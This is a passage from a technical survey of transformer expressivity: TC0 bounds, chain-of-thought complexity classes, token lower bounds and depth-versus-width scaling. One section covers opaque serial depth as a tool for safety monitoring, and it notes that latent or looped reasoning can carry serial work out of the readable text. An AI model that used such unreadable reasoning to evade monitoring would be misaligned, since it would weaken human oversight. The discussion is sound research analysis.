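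By Gasarch's standard, TC0 ≠ NC1 has better support than the 3SUM hypothesis had, because Barrington's theorem shows that the cup problem is as hard as any problem in NC1. The support is weaker than for P ≠ NP, since NC1 is a much smaller class than NP. Refuting TC0 ≠ NC1 might have little practical effect. A family of threshold circuits that solved the cup problem with n^1000 gates and a depth of one million would put the problem in TC0, but no real transformer could use it.

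### Bounds that need no conjecture

Studying weaker circuits is one way to avoid conjectures. In a monotone circuit, changing an input from 0 to 1 can never change the output from 1 to 0. Liu and colleagues cite a classical result that monotone threshold circuits of depth t − 1 need exponentially many gates to compute some formulas with t alternating layers of AND and OR. Monotonicity is a reasonable restriction for a model of mastery, because learning another prerequisite shouldn't make a student less ready. But transformers can have negative weights, so they aren't monotone and the result does not limit them.

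*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proved the first unconditional bound for transformers with several layers. Earlier unconditional bounds covered only one layer. The new bound applies to decoder-only models, which generate text and let each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

The task is a chain of table lookups. For example, a prompt might list the city where each firm is based, then each person's employer, then each person's sister, and finally give one name. The model has to find that person's sister, then her employer, then the employer's city. The tables appear in the reverse of the order the model needs them, so the positions in each table have no access to the name the lookup depends on. In the formal version, most lookups also use an extra number from the end of the prompt, which prevents the model from combining the tables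 in advance. The earlier tables are also much longer than the later ones.

Chen and colleagues analyse this as a communication problem. They cut the prompt into blocks and treat each block as a player that sees only its own text. One layer corresponds to one round of messages, in which a later block sends its attention queries to the earlier blocks and receives weighted sums of their contents. If the model has H attention heads, d numbers per head and p bits per number, each message has at most 2Hdp bits per token in the querying block. In a narrow model, this is far too little to transmit the long tables.

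The proof works through the model one layer at a time, keeping a large set of possible early tables that would all have produced the same messages so far. After L layers, the last position has received identical messages for many versions of the longest table. There are too many of these versions for them all to match on every entry that the answer could depend on. The model therefore gives the same answer in two cases that require different ones.

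For L lookups, the theorem shows that an L-layer model fails if

Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

The bound requires no assumption about TC0, but it holds only for enormously long prompts. For a one-layer model, the theorem applies only if Hdp (the number of heads, times the numbers per head, times the bits per number) is at most the prompt length raised to the power 1/16. A model with 64 heads, each with 128 numbers of 16 bits, has Hdp = 131,072, or 2^17, so the prompt must have at least 2^272 tokens, about 10^82. For two layers of the same width, the minimum rises to about 10^1310 tokens.

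The theorem also doesn't identify one task that models of every depth fail at. A model with L + 1 layers can do L lookups with a width that grows only as a power of log n, and so can a one-layer model that writes down each result. For any fixed L, the task is in AC0, since a circuit can do the lookups one after another. The theorem therefore shows what a narrow model gains from an extra layer, not which tasks lie outside a complexity class.

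The proof depends on the model being decoder-only. In an encoder, every position can attend to the whole input, so the positions holding the early tables could use information from the question. Chen and colleagues show that a comparable bound for encoders would imply a breakthrough on threshold circuits. The same kind of obstacle has kept TC0 ≠ NC1 unproven.

### From a capability to a formal problem

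Few people need a model to track shuffled cups or compute permanents. Applying the theory to mathematics or planning requires showing that the capability includes a problem the theory excludes, which is usually the weakest step in the argument.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* defines a problem as inherently serial if it lies outside NC (so that no power of log n is enough parallel time), and it assumes, like most theorists, that NC is smaller than P. The five-object task is not inherently serial by this definition, because a depth of about log n is enough. The hypothesis is that predicting cellular automata, simulating many interacting bodies, making sequential decisions and answering mathematical questions are inherently serial. If so, adding parallel computation alone will not be enough to solve them.

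The case is strongest for cellular automata. In Rule 110, each cell in a row is black or white, and its colour in the next row depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Eight rules define the system, yet it can run any computer program, and predicting a cell many rows ahead is P-complete. Similar constructions exist for physical simulation. Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli showed in 1982 that colliding billiard balls can imitate any computer, so a method that can predict every such system can also predict the output of any program.

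These proofs concern the hardest cases, which are usually constructed for the purpose. The paper also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a problem is probably inherently serial if the obvious way to solve it is a long chain of dependent steps. Rule 90 is a counterexample. It updates a row of cells step by step using eight rules, but each new cell is 1 exactly when one of its two neighbours is 1 and the other is 0. A cell N rows down therefore depends only on whether an easily identified set of starting cells contains an odd number of 1s. TC0 circuits can compute this without simulating the rows in between. Similarly, one can calculate the orbit of one planet around one star from a formula, without simulating each day.

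For mathematics, the paper points out that solving a grade-school word problem resembles evaluating an arithmetic circuit, which is P-complete. But word problems are that hard only if they can encode arbitrary circuits. It isn't enough that circuit evaluation can solve them. Word problems of any length probably can encode arbitrary circuits, but grade-school problems typically take fewer than ten steps, and a model with 80 layers may have enough depth for that in a single pass.

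The paper also cites experiments in which serial computation helped. In one, on a simulated humanoid, an eight-layer network with 256 units per layer did better than a four-layer network with 4,096 units per layer. This is evidence that depth is useful, but both networks have a fixed number of layers, so they belong to the same class under the theory. The deeper one may have been easier to train for this task.

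*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* acknowledges that a parallel method may solve most instances that occur in practice, or give good enough approximate answers. It also proves that approximation does not always help, using circuits of alternating AND and OR gates in which the task is to find the depth of the deepest gate that outputs 1. Lefteris Kirousis and Paul Spirakis showed in 1988 that even estimating this depth to within a constant factor is P-complete.

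The paper turns this into a decision problem. An agent chooses between such a circuit and a simple chain of gates of known length, and its reward depends on how deep a gate with output 1 it can select. If an agent always earned at least a fixed fraction of the best possible reward, its choices between the circuit and chains of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on would reveal roughly how deep the circuit goes. These choices can all run in parallel, so a highly parallel agent of this quality would give a highly parallel solution to a P-complete problem.

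The theorem shows that some decision problems are inherently serial even to approximate, but it doesn't show that driving or managing a warehouse is one of them. The paper mentions several ways around the result. In some applications, very bad decisions may be tolerable if they are rare. A long, serial training process might also find a good policy and store it in a form that runs much faster.

How much worst-case hardness matters for typical inputs depends on the task. For Liu and colleagues' majority trees, counting is a useful shortcut. When random coin flips decide which of the basic concepts a student has mastered, a predictor that sees only the fraction mastered is right 80% of the time with 27 basic concepts, and 68% of the time with 729. (The transformers that they trained did about equally well.)

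Random shuffles of five cups allow no such shortcut. Suppose a solver is right on 60% of random lists, and someone wants the answer for one hard list. They choose one random rearrangement for each entry. They combine the first entry with the first random rearrangement, and replace each later entry with a single move that undoes the previous random rearrangement, does the original entry, and then does the next random one. Every entry is now completely random, but all the added moves cancel except the last, which is easy to undo. The solver therefore has a 60% chance of being right about the hard list. Repeating this with new random choices and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

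A constant-depth circuit with majority gates can carry out all these extra steps. If no such circuits can solve the cup problem, even with random choices built in for each n, then every fixed-depth transformer that answers in one pass falls below 60% accuracy on random shuffles at some lengths.

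## What intermediate reasoning steps add

Most current systems write a chain of thought, a series of tokens that the model produces before its answer and reads back as input. This can take them beyond the TC0 bound on a single forward pass, and theorists know fairly precisely how the gain depends on the number of tokens.

### Another pass for every token

In an 80-layer model, a result that first appears at layer 80 can only influence the choice of the next token. Once the model reads that token back, the result returns at the first layer, and all 80 layers can build on it. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the result's depth to zero. By writing 1,000 tokens, the model can carry out about 80,000 dependent stages instead of 80.

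Later passes can attend to the vectors of earlier ones, but each layer reads only what the layer below it produced, so only the token carries a result from the top layer back to the bottom. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries only about 17 bits, while a vector may hold thousands of numbers.

The extra tokens also have to depend on what the model computed. Tokens fixed in advance, such as a row of dots, are only padding. *Ceiling of a Task* proves more generally that replacing a finished chain with filler, or with any text a TC0 circuit could produce from the question alone, reduces the model's accuracy to what some TC0 circuit could achieve without the chain.

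Theorists use CoT(t) to mean the class of yes/no problems that some fixed-depth transformer can solve by generating roughly t tokens, the last of which is the answer. The number t may grow with the input length n.

### The five cups, line by line

With written steps, the cup problem becomes easy. The model writes down the order of the cups after each rearrangement. For the earlier list s, r, s (swap the first two cups, move the first cup to the end, swap again), it writes

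BACDE, ACDEB, CADEB

Each line depends only on the line before it and the next rearrangement in the list. Attention can retrieve both, and a table with 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries gives the new order. The table stays the same size however long the list is. A list of n rearrangements therefore takes n lines, or n tokens if each of the 120 orders has its own token.

*Ceiling of a Task* tests this with the 60 rearrangements that consist of an even number of swaps, which make the problem just as hard. Four-layer transformers trained to write every line were right on all test lists, which had lengths of up to 128. When filler replaced the chain, their accuracy fell to about 1 in 60, which is chance. Other models were trained with the correct running result at every position but had to answer without a chain. They could follow about 8 rearrangements with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight.

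Models trained to write only some of the lines, such as every second or fourth, never did better than chance. Four layers can follow about 30 rearrangements in one pass, so they should easily be able to combine a few per line, and the circuit bound does not explain the failure. Training probably failed to find weights that would do this.

The same paper tested Qwen3-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, on a version of the problem worded as rotations of an object. With its full chain of thought, the model named the right final orientation 62% of the time after 4 rotations and 29% after 8. Without a chain of thought, it was never right more than 3% of the time. Written steps helped, but the model still did not carry out the simple procedure reliably.

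### From computing time to tokens

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, compared written tokens with the running time of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a fixed number of internal states and one or more tapes divided into cells. At each step it reads one cell on each tape, and a fixed table determines what it writes there, which way it moves and which state it enters. TIME(t) is the class of problems that such a machine can solve in about t steps. Up to logarithmic factors on the right-hand side,

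TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

The left half means t tokens can do the work of t machine steps. The right half limits what t tokens can do, because a Turing machine can imitate the transformer by running all its passes over a text that grows from n to n + t tokens. Attention compares each position with every earlier one, so this takes about (n + t)² comparisons of short numbers.

The memory needed to simulate the transformer is also limited. The simulating machine can store just the written tokens and recompute everything else as needed. A single pass takes only logarithmic memory, so the total is about t + log n for t intermediate steps on an input of length n.

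| Tokens written | Enough for | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| none | part or all of TC0 | TC0 |
| about log n | no problem known to need them | TC0 |
| about n | everything a Turing machine does in linear time, including the five cups | time about n², memory about n |
| about n² | finding whether a route exists in a town of one-way streets | time about n⁴, memory about n² |
| any power of n | everything in P | P |

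For chains of logarithmic length, the memory argument only limits the model to the class L, but Li and colleagues lower that limit to TC0. With a fixed vocabulary, there are only polynomially many possible chains of that length, so a circuit can check them all in parallel, testing whether the model would have written every token in each chain. Exactly one chain passes, and the circuit outputs its answer. So if TC0 ≠ NC1, neither a fixed number of tokens nor about log n tokens would help with the cups. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) proves the same for a task that involves following a chain of links, which a single-layer transformer can solve if it may write enough steps.

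A number of intermediate tokens proportional to the input length n is enough for any task that requires keeping track of a fixed number of possible states. It is probably not enough to decide whether an arbitrary context-free grammar, the kind that describes nested phrases, generates a given string. Every known algorithm for that problem takes more than n² time, while the computation a transformer does with that many tokens takes only about n².

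An ordinary computer can solve the route problem in linear time. A Turing machine takes about n² steps because it has to move along its tape to reach stored data, so the theorem gives an upper bound of about n² tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that transformers can solve the problem with fewer.

When the number of tokens may be any power of n, the theorem's lower and upper bounds coincide, because the square of a polynomial is also a polynomial, and the transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. According to Merrill and Sabharwal, this was the first exact match between a type of transformer and a standard complexity class, though they add that running a large model that many times would probably be impractical.

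### Writing out a Turing machine

To prove the left half, Merrill and Sabharwal built a transformer that writes one token per machine step. Each token records only what changed: the new state, the symbols written and the moves. Consider a machine that adds 1 to the binary number 1011. It starts at the right-hand end of the input and writes the result on a second tape. Its four tokens are

- carry, write 0, move left
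- carry, write 0, move left
- no carry, write 1, move left
- no carry, write 1, stop

and the second tape then holds 1100.

No token contains the whole tape, so at each step the model has to compute which symbol the machine is reading on each tape. It finds the current cell by adding up the earlier moves. On the input tape, it attends to the input token at that position. On any other tape, it attends to the most recent step at which the machine was on the same cell and retrieves the symbol written there. If there was no such step, the cell is blank. The small network at each position then looks up the next action in the machine's table. All this takes a fixed number of layers.

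Matching the cells is harder than it sounds, because attention computes averages rather than sums. If the machine is on cell 3, the vector at position i contains 3/i, while the vector at position j, from an earlier visit, contains 3/j. The construction solves this with layer normalization, an operation in most transformers that rescales a vector to a standard length. For a machine on cell h, the model forms the vector (h/i, 1/i, −h/i, −1/i) and rescales it to length 1, which removes the dependence on i. The dot product of the vectors for cells q and k is then

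(qk + 1) / √((q² + 1)(k² + 1))

which equals 1 only if q = k. For cells 3 and 4 it is about 0.997.

The differences shrink quickly, however. For cells 1,000 and 1,001, the score is below 1 by only about 5 × 10⁻¹³. Log precision allows enough bits to detect this, about 41 here, but 16-bit arithmetic does not. The construction also needs attention that averages only over the highest scores, positions that cannot attend to themselves, and normalization of selected parts of a vector. It proves that suitable weights exist in an idealized transformer, and is not a description of how trained language models reason. (The upper limits hold with or without these assumptions.)

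### One token per gate

Li and colleagues proved that, even at constant precision, T tokens are enough to simulate any Boolean circuit with T gates, if the length of the vectors grows with log n. The model writes the output of one gate at a time, in an order that puts every gate after its inputs. The position vector for each token stores the type of the next gate and the indices of its two inputs. Attention copies the values of those inputs, and the small network combines them. A few bits per number are enough because the model never has to count over many positions.

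The position vectors encode the circuit, so they may differ for each input length. With polynomially many tokens, these transformers solve exactly the problems in P/poly, the class of problems with polynomial-size circuits. This class contains P, and it does not require that a single program can generate the circuits for all input lengths.

At constant precision, the benefit of writing intermediate steps doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture. In a single pass, a transformer can solve only problems in AC0, and theorists have proved that the cup problem is outside AC0. A transformer can solve the cup problem if it writes a linear number of intermediate tokens.

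This construction makes poor use of the transformer's parallelism, because the model must write a million tokens for a circuit with a million gates even if the circuit has only three layers. Li and colleagues show that a wider model can do much more per token. If the vector length can grow as a power of n and the precision as log n, T tokens are equivalent to T + 1 gates, each of which can be an entire TC0 computation. Such a model could therefore follow the cups with only about n/log n lines. A list of log n rearrangements has only polynomially many possible versions, so a lookup table can combine the whole list in one step.

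*The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) shows that little of this power has to come from the network. A single artificial neuron, which outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold, can also solve every problem in P/poly if it reads back polynomially many of its own outputs.

### Small models with and without steps

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers with up to 12 layers. One task was to combine rearrangements of five objects. Another, iterated squaring, was to square a number repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after dividing by a prime below 1,000. With the prime 997, starting from 2 gives 4, 16, 256, 731 and so on. In the circuit value task, the model had to find the output of a circuit described in the prompt. The table gives the accuracy of models that answered directly.

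| Task | Length | 1 layer | 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrangements | 3 | 72% | 100% |
| Rearrangements | 36 | 20% | 20% |
| Iterated squaring | 6 | 19% | 52% |
| Iterated squaring | 126 | 12% | 11% |
| Circuit value | 15 | 66% | 100% |
| Circuit value | 63 | 62% | 66% |

Random guessing scores 20% on rearrangements, where the score counts each of the five objects separately, and 50% on circuit value. Models that wrote the intermediate results did far better. They solved all three tasks once they had more than a few layers, and a single layer was enough for iterated squaring.

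The circuit bound explains only some of the failures of models without intermediate steps. On rearrangements, even the 12-layer models were at chance for lists of six, although combining neighbouring rearrangements in pairs would take only three rounds. Li and colleagues also tested addition modulo 2, which is in TC0, and models with up to three layers were at chance from length 15. Iterated squaring with such small primes is also in TC0, because the remainders soon start to repeat and a circuit could count the squarings and look up the answer in a fixed table. Cryptographers' conjecture that squaring cannot be sped up is about products of two large primes, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their version of the task does not meet the conjecture's conditions.

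In a more informative comparison, the researchers gave some models the intermediate results as extra training targets but did not let them read these results back. This rules out the explanation that written steps help only by providing more information during training. Shallow models trained this way learned modular addition at moderate lengths but did not learn to combine rearrangements, as the theory predicts.

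### Slightly more steps, strictly more problems

Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem leaves a gap between t and t², so it does not show whether a small increase in the number of tokens always helps. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that it does. For any reasonable number of steps r(n) that is at least n, and any ε > 0,

CoT(r) ⊊ CoT(r^(1+ε))

For example, some problems need more than a linear number of tokens but can be solved with n^1.01. The proof requires no unproved conjecture.

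It starts from the time hierarchy theorem of 1965, which shows that Turing machines can solve strictly more problems when they have sufficiently more time. Moving back and forth between tokens and machine steps gives

CoT(n) ⊆ TIME(n³) ⊊ TIME(n⁹) ⊆ CoT(n⁹)

so n⁹ tokens are more powerful than n. To narrow the gap, Le and colleagues use padding. Suppose that n² tokens were no more powerful than n, and take any problem that a transformer can solve with n³ tokens. Add meaningless stars to each input until its length is N = n^1.5. The old method still takes n³ tokens, but this is now only N², relative to the longer input. By the assumption, another transformer solves the padded problem with about N tokens.

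A third transformer can then solve the original problem by writing the stars itself and continuing as the second one would. It needs about n^1.5 tokens for the stars and about as many for the rest, a total of less than n². So n³ tokens would be no more powerful than n². The same argument extends the equality to n⁵ and then to n⁹, which contradicts the gap already proved. Starting from n^1.01 instead of n² takes ten rounds rather than three.

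Much of the technical work is making the transformers ignore the stars at the right moments. The proof does not cover chains shorter than the input, and nobody knows whether an extra logarithmic factor is enough to gain expressive power. The proof also doesn't identify a practical task that needs the additional tokens.

### How many steps a given problem needs

Running times give a simple lower limit on the length of the chain of thought for particular problems. If every algorithm for a problem takes at least t steps on an input of length n, and one forward pass takes about n² steps, then the chain needs at least about t/n² tokens. But for natural problems in P, theorists can rarely prove that t must be more than about n, which makes the limit useless. Researchers have therefore turned to simplified models of the transformer, where they can prove more.

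*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies models in which each attention head copies the value at a single position. It shows that if the chain grows more slowly than the input, a small share of the symbols in a long input, say 1%, can be fixed so that the other 99% no longer affect the answer. The fixed symbols attract the attention heads, so each vector depends on only a few of the unfixed symbols. Fixing those few for every token in the chain then determines the whole chain and still leaves most of the input free.

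For parity, this is impossible, because changing any one bit changes the answer. A chain for parity therefore needs a number of tokens proportional to the input length. Similar arguments apply to other tasks:

| Task | Tokens needed | Tokens known to be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of N bits | about N | about N |
| Middle digit of the product of two N-digit numbers | about N | about N log N |
| Median of N numbers | about N | about N |
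| Is there a route, with E one-way links between V points? | about E log V | about E log V |

These limits are unconditional, and the first three tasks are inside TC0. The paper also proves that any task with a fixed number of states either is in AC0, where hard-attention models need no chain, or needs a linear number of tokens. The cup problem is outside AC0, so for these models writing n lines is optimal up to a constant factor.

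Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Reasoning*, instead limit how much information can pass from one part of the text to another. They cut the text at an arbitrary point and assume that only a short summary of the earlier part, plus a few individual tokens, can reach the later part in each pass. The summary cannot depend on what comes after the cut. If its size is fixed, deciding whether most of n bits are 1 takes at least about n reasoning tokens, because the summary cannot hold the count. The same limit applies to finding two numbers in a list that cancel out a third number, and finding a route through a network of m one-way links takes at least about m tokens. Following k links through a table takes only about k tokens, even if the table is much longer than k.

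The two approaches give different results for parity. In Tomlinson and colleagues' model, parity needs no chain, because a one-bit summary, odd or even, is enough. Softmax transformers with log precision can in principle compute both parity and majority in one pass. A lower limit on chain length is therefore only as reliable as the simplified model used to prove it. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether more realistic transformers could be trained to use much shorter chains.

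The available measurements are mostly consistent with linear growth in token use as problems get larger. Tomlinson and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since superseded, on 500 examples at each of several problem sizes up to 101. With reasoning off or at its minimum, accuracy fell to chance. With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 was almost always right, and its token use grew roughly in proportion to problem size. Gemini used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on some problems of size 101, and was right only about 75% of the time on larger instances of the majority problem.

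Some of this reasoning was unnecessary. When GPT-5.2 had to write its reasoning in its visible answer, 200 words were enough for near-perfect accuracy on the number-matching and route problems of size 101, while 50 or 100 were not. Better training could reduce the number of tokens needed per item, but if that number grows linearly with input size, any fixed limit will be too small for large enough inputs.

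### The limits that remain

With a chain of thought, forecasters need to ask how many tokens a task takes rather than whether a transformer can do it. The one-pass bound excludes tracking objects, finding routes, parsing with a given grammar and reasoning with if–then rules, but these tasks are all in P. A forecast that transformers will never do one of them has to rest on something other than TC0. A forecaster could argue that the chain will be too long to afford, that errors will build up along it, or that training will not find the procedure. The constructions do not rule out this last possibility. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) points out that most of them show only that someone could set the weights by hand.

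If P ≠ NP, some tasks stay out of reach even with polynomially many tokens. They include deciding whether a logical formula's variables can be set to true or false so that the formula is true, deciding whether any plan reaches a goal, and computing the permanent of a matrix. The proofs that a transformer cannot solve planning or compute the permanent in one pass needed no conjecture, but this result does, because nobody has proved that either task lies outside P. The same limits apply to ordinary computer programs, because if a transformer cannot solve such a problem with polynomially many tokens, no program can solve it in polynomial time. The limits concern exact answers to the hardest cases, and people already rely on software that solves many large instances of NP-hard problems to schedule flights and check chip designs.

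## What the limits mean for a model of a given size

The TC0 theorem describes a fixed model whose input grows without limit. Developers scale by building larger models, usually with more layers, while the models' inputs stay below some maximum length. In a series of models with 32, 80 and 120 layers, the theorem applies to each model but not to the trend that a forecaster extrapolates across them, because depth changes from one model to the next.

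The theorem also doesn't give a length at which any particular model must start to fail. If TC0 ≠ NC1, every fixed model fails at some length, but that length could be 50 or 50 billion. For any N, a large enough table could hold the answers for every list of up to N rearrangements, and a transformer with a few extremely wide layers could contain that table. For lists of ten, the table would need 120¹⁰ rows, about 6 × 10²⁰. Nobody could build it, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

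Trained transformers may work more like a set of separate lookup tables than like one general method. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) found in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* that transformers trained on state tracking learn a separate solution for each sequence length and share little or nothing between them.

### The cups as a tree

To estimate how far a real model could get, we need a specific method and the number of layers that method uses. For the five cups, the obvious method is to merge neighbouring rearrangements in pairs. With eight rearrangements, the first round leaves four, the second leaves two, and the third gives the answer. Each merge is a lookup in the table of 120 × 120 entries, and all the merges in a round can happen at the same time. So k rounds are enough for 2^k rearrangements.

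The number of layers a round takes depends on the construction. Each position must determine whether it takes part in the round, find its partner, fetch the partner's rearrangement and combine it with its own. Suppose, as an illustration, that this takes four layers and that nothing else in the model uses any. A 32-layer model could then complete eight rounds and an 80-layer model twenty. The table shows how much the number of rounds depends on that assumption.

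| Layers per round (assumed) | Longest list with 32 layers | Longest list with 80 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65,536 | about 10¹² |
| 4 | 256 | 1,048,576 |
| 8 | 16 | 1,024 |

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, replaced the assumption with a proof. They constructed transformers with

4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5

layers that handle inputs of length n, where the brackets mean rounding up. The result covers every regular language, meaning every yes/no question that a machine with a fixed number of states can answer by reading the input once. The cup problem is one of these. If the model repeats a single block of layers, the formula becomes 8⌈log₂ n⌉ + 9, because the block has to calculate afresh which positions take part in each round. Separate layers can have this information built in.

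The paper gives a maximum length of 107 for 32 layers and 440,000 for 80 layers. These figures allow fractional rounds. If only whole rounds count, the formula gives 64 and 262,144, so the 48 extra layers increase the maximum length by a factor of about four thousand.

The same paper treats the route problem in a similar way. The model keeps one token for each pair of stations and records whether a route of at most one link connects them. It then looks for a station k with a recorded route from i to k and another from k to j, which doubles the maximum length of the recorded routes. With 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers, it can handle n stations, so a 32-layer model can handle 128 and an 80-layer model 2.1 billion. Merrill and Sabharwal call the larger limit practically unbounded, but the construction also needs n³ padding tokens, which is 2.1 million for 128 stations and about 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion.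 Context length would therefore limit a real model long before the number of layers did.

All these figures are lengths that some setting of the weights can handle, and a model won't necessarily fail on longer sequences. A wide enough layer could merge three rearrangements at once, using a table of 1.7 million entries, and so handle a longer sequence in the same number of rounds. Proofs that a model must fail beyond some length are scarcer. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) cites one for a particular task, in which tracking an entity through n changes requires log n + 1 layers.

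### Adding layers, width or written steps

The tree also shows why it matters whether a model grows in depth or in width. Going from a thousand rearrangements to a million takes 40 more layers by Merrill and Sabharwal's formula, from 45 to 85. Extra width is a poor substitute, because a transformer with a fixed number of layers stays in TC0 even if its width grows as any power of n. If TC0 ≠ NC1, its width must therefore grow faster than every power of n to track the cups. Written steps do work, but the number of tokens must grow faster than log n, whereas a number of layers proportional to log n is enough.

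To test this, Merrill and Sabharwal trained small transformers on 100 million lists of rearrangements of five objects, using only the 60 that consist of an even number of swaps. The models had to give the running result at every position, up to position 1,024. For each size, the researchers took the best of several training runs and recorded the last position at which accuracy was at least 95%. They varied the depth from 6 to 24 layers at a width of 512, and the width from 128 to 1,024 at a depth of six layers. The results fit two simple formulas:

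- layers = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8
- n = 7.2 log₂ (width) − 41.7

According to the fits, adding about five layers doubles the number of rearrangements a model can handle, while doubling the width adds about seven. A 24-layer model can handle roughly 300 rearrangements. A six-layer model would need a width of about 2 × 10¹⁴ numbers at each position to handle as many.

A transformer's parameter count is roughly proportional to its number of layers times the square of its width. Doubling the width therefore quadruples the parameter count, but lets the model handle only seven more rearrangements. Going from 24 layers to 29 adds about a fifth more parameters and doubles the length of the sequence it can handle. Two models with equal parameter counts, and perhaps equal loss, can therefore differ greatly on this task, and a scaling law based only on total parameters does not capture the difference.

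The slope of 4.8 layers per doubling is close to the 4 in the theoretical construction, which is good evidence that training can produce something like the tree. But these models were trained only on this task, with the correct running result supplied at every position, while a language model's training data contains few long shuffles. The largest model in the experiment had only 24 layers, so applying the fit to 80 would be a long extrapolation. Merrill and Sabharwal add that width may matter more than depth for other tasks, such as those that rely on stored knowledge.

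### Counting serial steps in real models

Layers are a crude unit, since one layer can do more than another. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) uses circuit depth instead. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of dependent operations between two points that people can read. The paper's motivation is safety monitoring. If a model can do only a limited amount of step-by-step work between one written token and the next, longer reasoning has to appear in the text, where people can check it.

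Adding or multiplying two numbers, taking the larger or smaller of them, or applying a function such as an exponential to a single number counts as one step. Operations that run in parallel count only once, so adding up n numbers in pairs takes log₂ n steps, rounded up.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

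- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and sets negative results to zero, which takes 2 steps.
- In the second, each unit multiplies four values by weights (1 step), adds them up (2 steps) and sets negative results to zero (1 step), for a total of 4.
- The output multiplies four values by weights and adds them up, which takes 3.

The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. The same calculation was done by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models. In that calculation, T is the number of tokens in the context.

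| Model | Depth | At maximum context length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

With 27 times the parameters, the largest model has only 2.6 times the depth of the smallest. Doubling the length of the text adds 20 steps to a total of more than 11,000. Parameters can even grow while depth stays low. The researchers also ran an automatic calculator on a design with 91 billion parameters, split into "experts" of which each token uses only a few. It gave a depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B on the same calculator. (The design had only 28 layers, so the experts alone don't account for the gap.)

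These numbers are upper bounds, because each comes from one particular circuit for the network and a shallower circuit might compute the same function. The definition considers only circuits whose size is polynomial in the number of parameters, because a giant lookup table would otherwise make every network look shallow. The bounds don't measure skill, since the calculation uses only the architecture and a Gemma model with random weights gets the same number as the trained one. A depth of 11,662 also doesn't mean that the model can follow 11,662 updates one after another, because many of the steps are additions inside matrix multiplications.

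The measure is most useful for comparing designs. In the table below, L is the number of layers, D the width, T the number of tokens and C the number of latent steps. In a latent step, the model feeds a vector back to itself without writing a token. The last column uses L = 80, D = 8,192, T = 131,072 and C = 1,000, and ignores constant factors.

| Design | Depth grows as | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
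| Transformer that writes readable tokens | L (log T + log D) | 2,400 |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) log D | 1.7 million |
| Transformer with latent chain of thought | L C (log T + log D) | 2.4 million |

A recurrent network carries a memory from each token to the next, so its longest chain can pass through every token in the text as well as every layer. If a model has a lasting memory that people can't read, L, T and D don't limit the length of its longest chain, because the model can repeatedly read the memory, work on the contents and store the result.

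### Looped layers and latent steps

Looping runs the same block of layers several times within one pass, which gives a model more depth without more parameters. Latent chain of thought is similar. In one such method, Coconut, the model uses its last vector directly as the next input instead of choosing a token, so each step can pass on far more information than a token could.

*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) shows that the number of steps needed to evaluate a circuit grows with the circuit's depth for looped and latent models, but with its size for models that write out their steps. For a circuit with a million gates arranged in 20 levels, a looped or latent model can evaluate all the gates in a level together and finish in about 20 steps, while a model that writes one gate per token needs about a million.

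The theorem behind this concerns step counts that grow as a power of log n. With log^k n loops or latent steps, models with log precision solve exactly the problems in TC^k, the class defined like TC0 but with circuits whose depth grows as log^k n. Merrill and Sabharwal had already proved a version of this for looped transformers with padding tokens. With the same number of written tokens, the models can solve only problems in TC^(k−1). This is because a constant-depth circuit can replace each block of log n tokens in the chain, so stacking the circuits for all log^(k−1) n blocks gives a total depth of about log^(k−1) n.

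The latent model takes fewer steps, but in Xu and Sato's construction it must hold the values of many gates at once, so its parameter count grows with the size of the circuit. The model that writes its steps can stay much smaller. The comparison also counts a loop and a token as one step each, although a loop recomputes the vectors at every position and a token adds only one position. Xu and Sato defend this by arguing that modern hardware takes about the same time for either.

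A transformer can also combine looping and writing. Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, construct a transformer that simulates a Turing machine and runs its block L times for each token it writes. It needs only 1/L as many tokens and 1/L as much context as the version without loops. A computation that took 10,000 tokens would take 1,000 with ten loops per token, and the text would record every tenth step. The number of visible tokens is therefore a poor guide to how much serial work such a model has done. Zhou and Lu report no experiments. Their construction assumes that the input is already in the model's memory in a special arrangement, and they don't count the computation needed to put it there.

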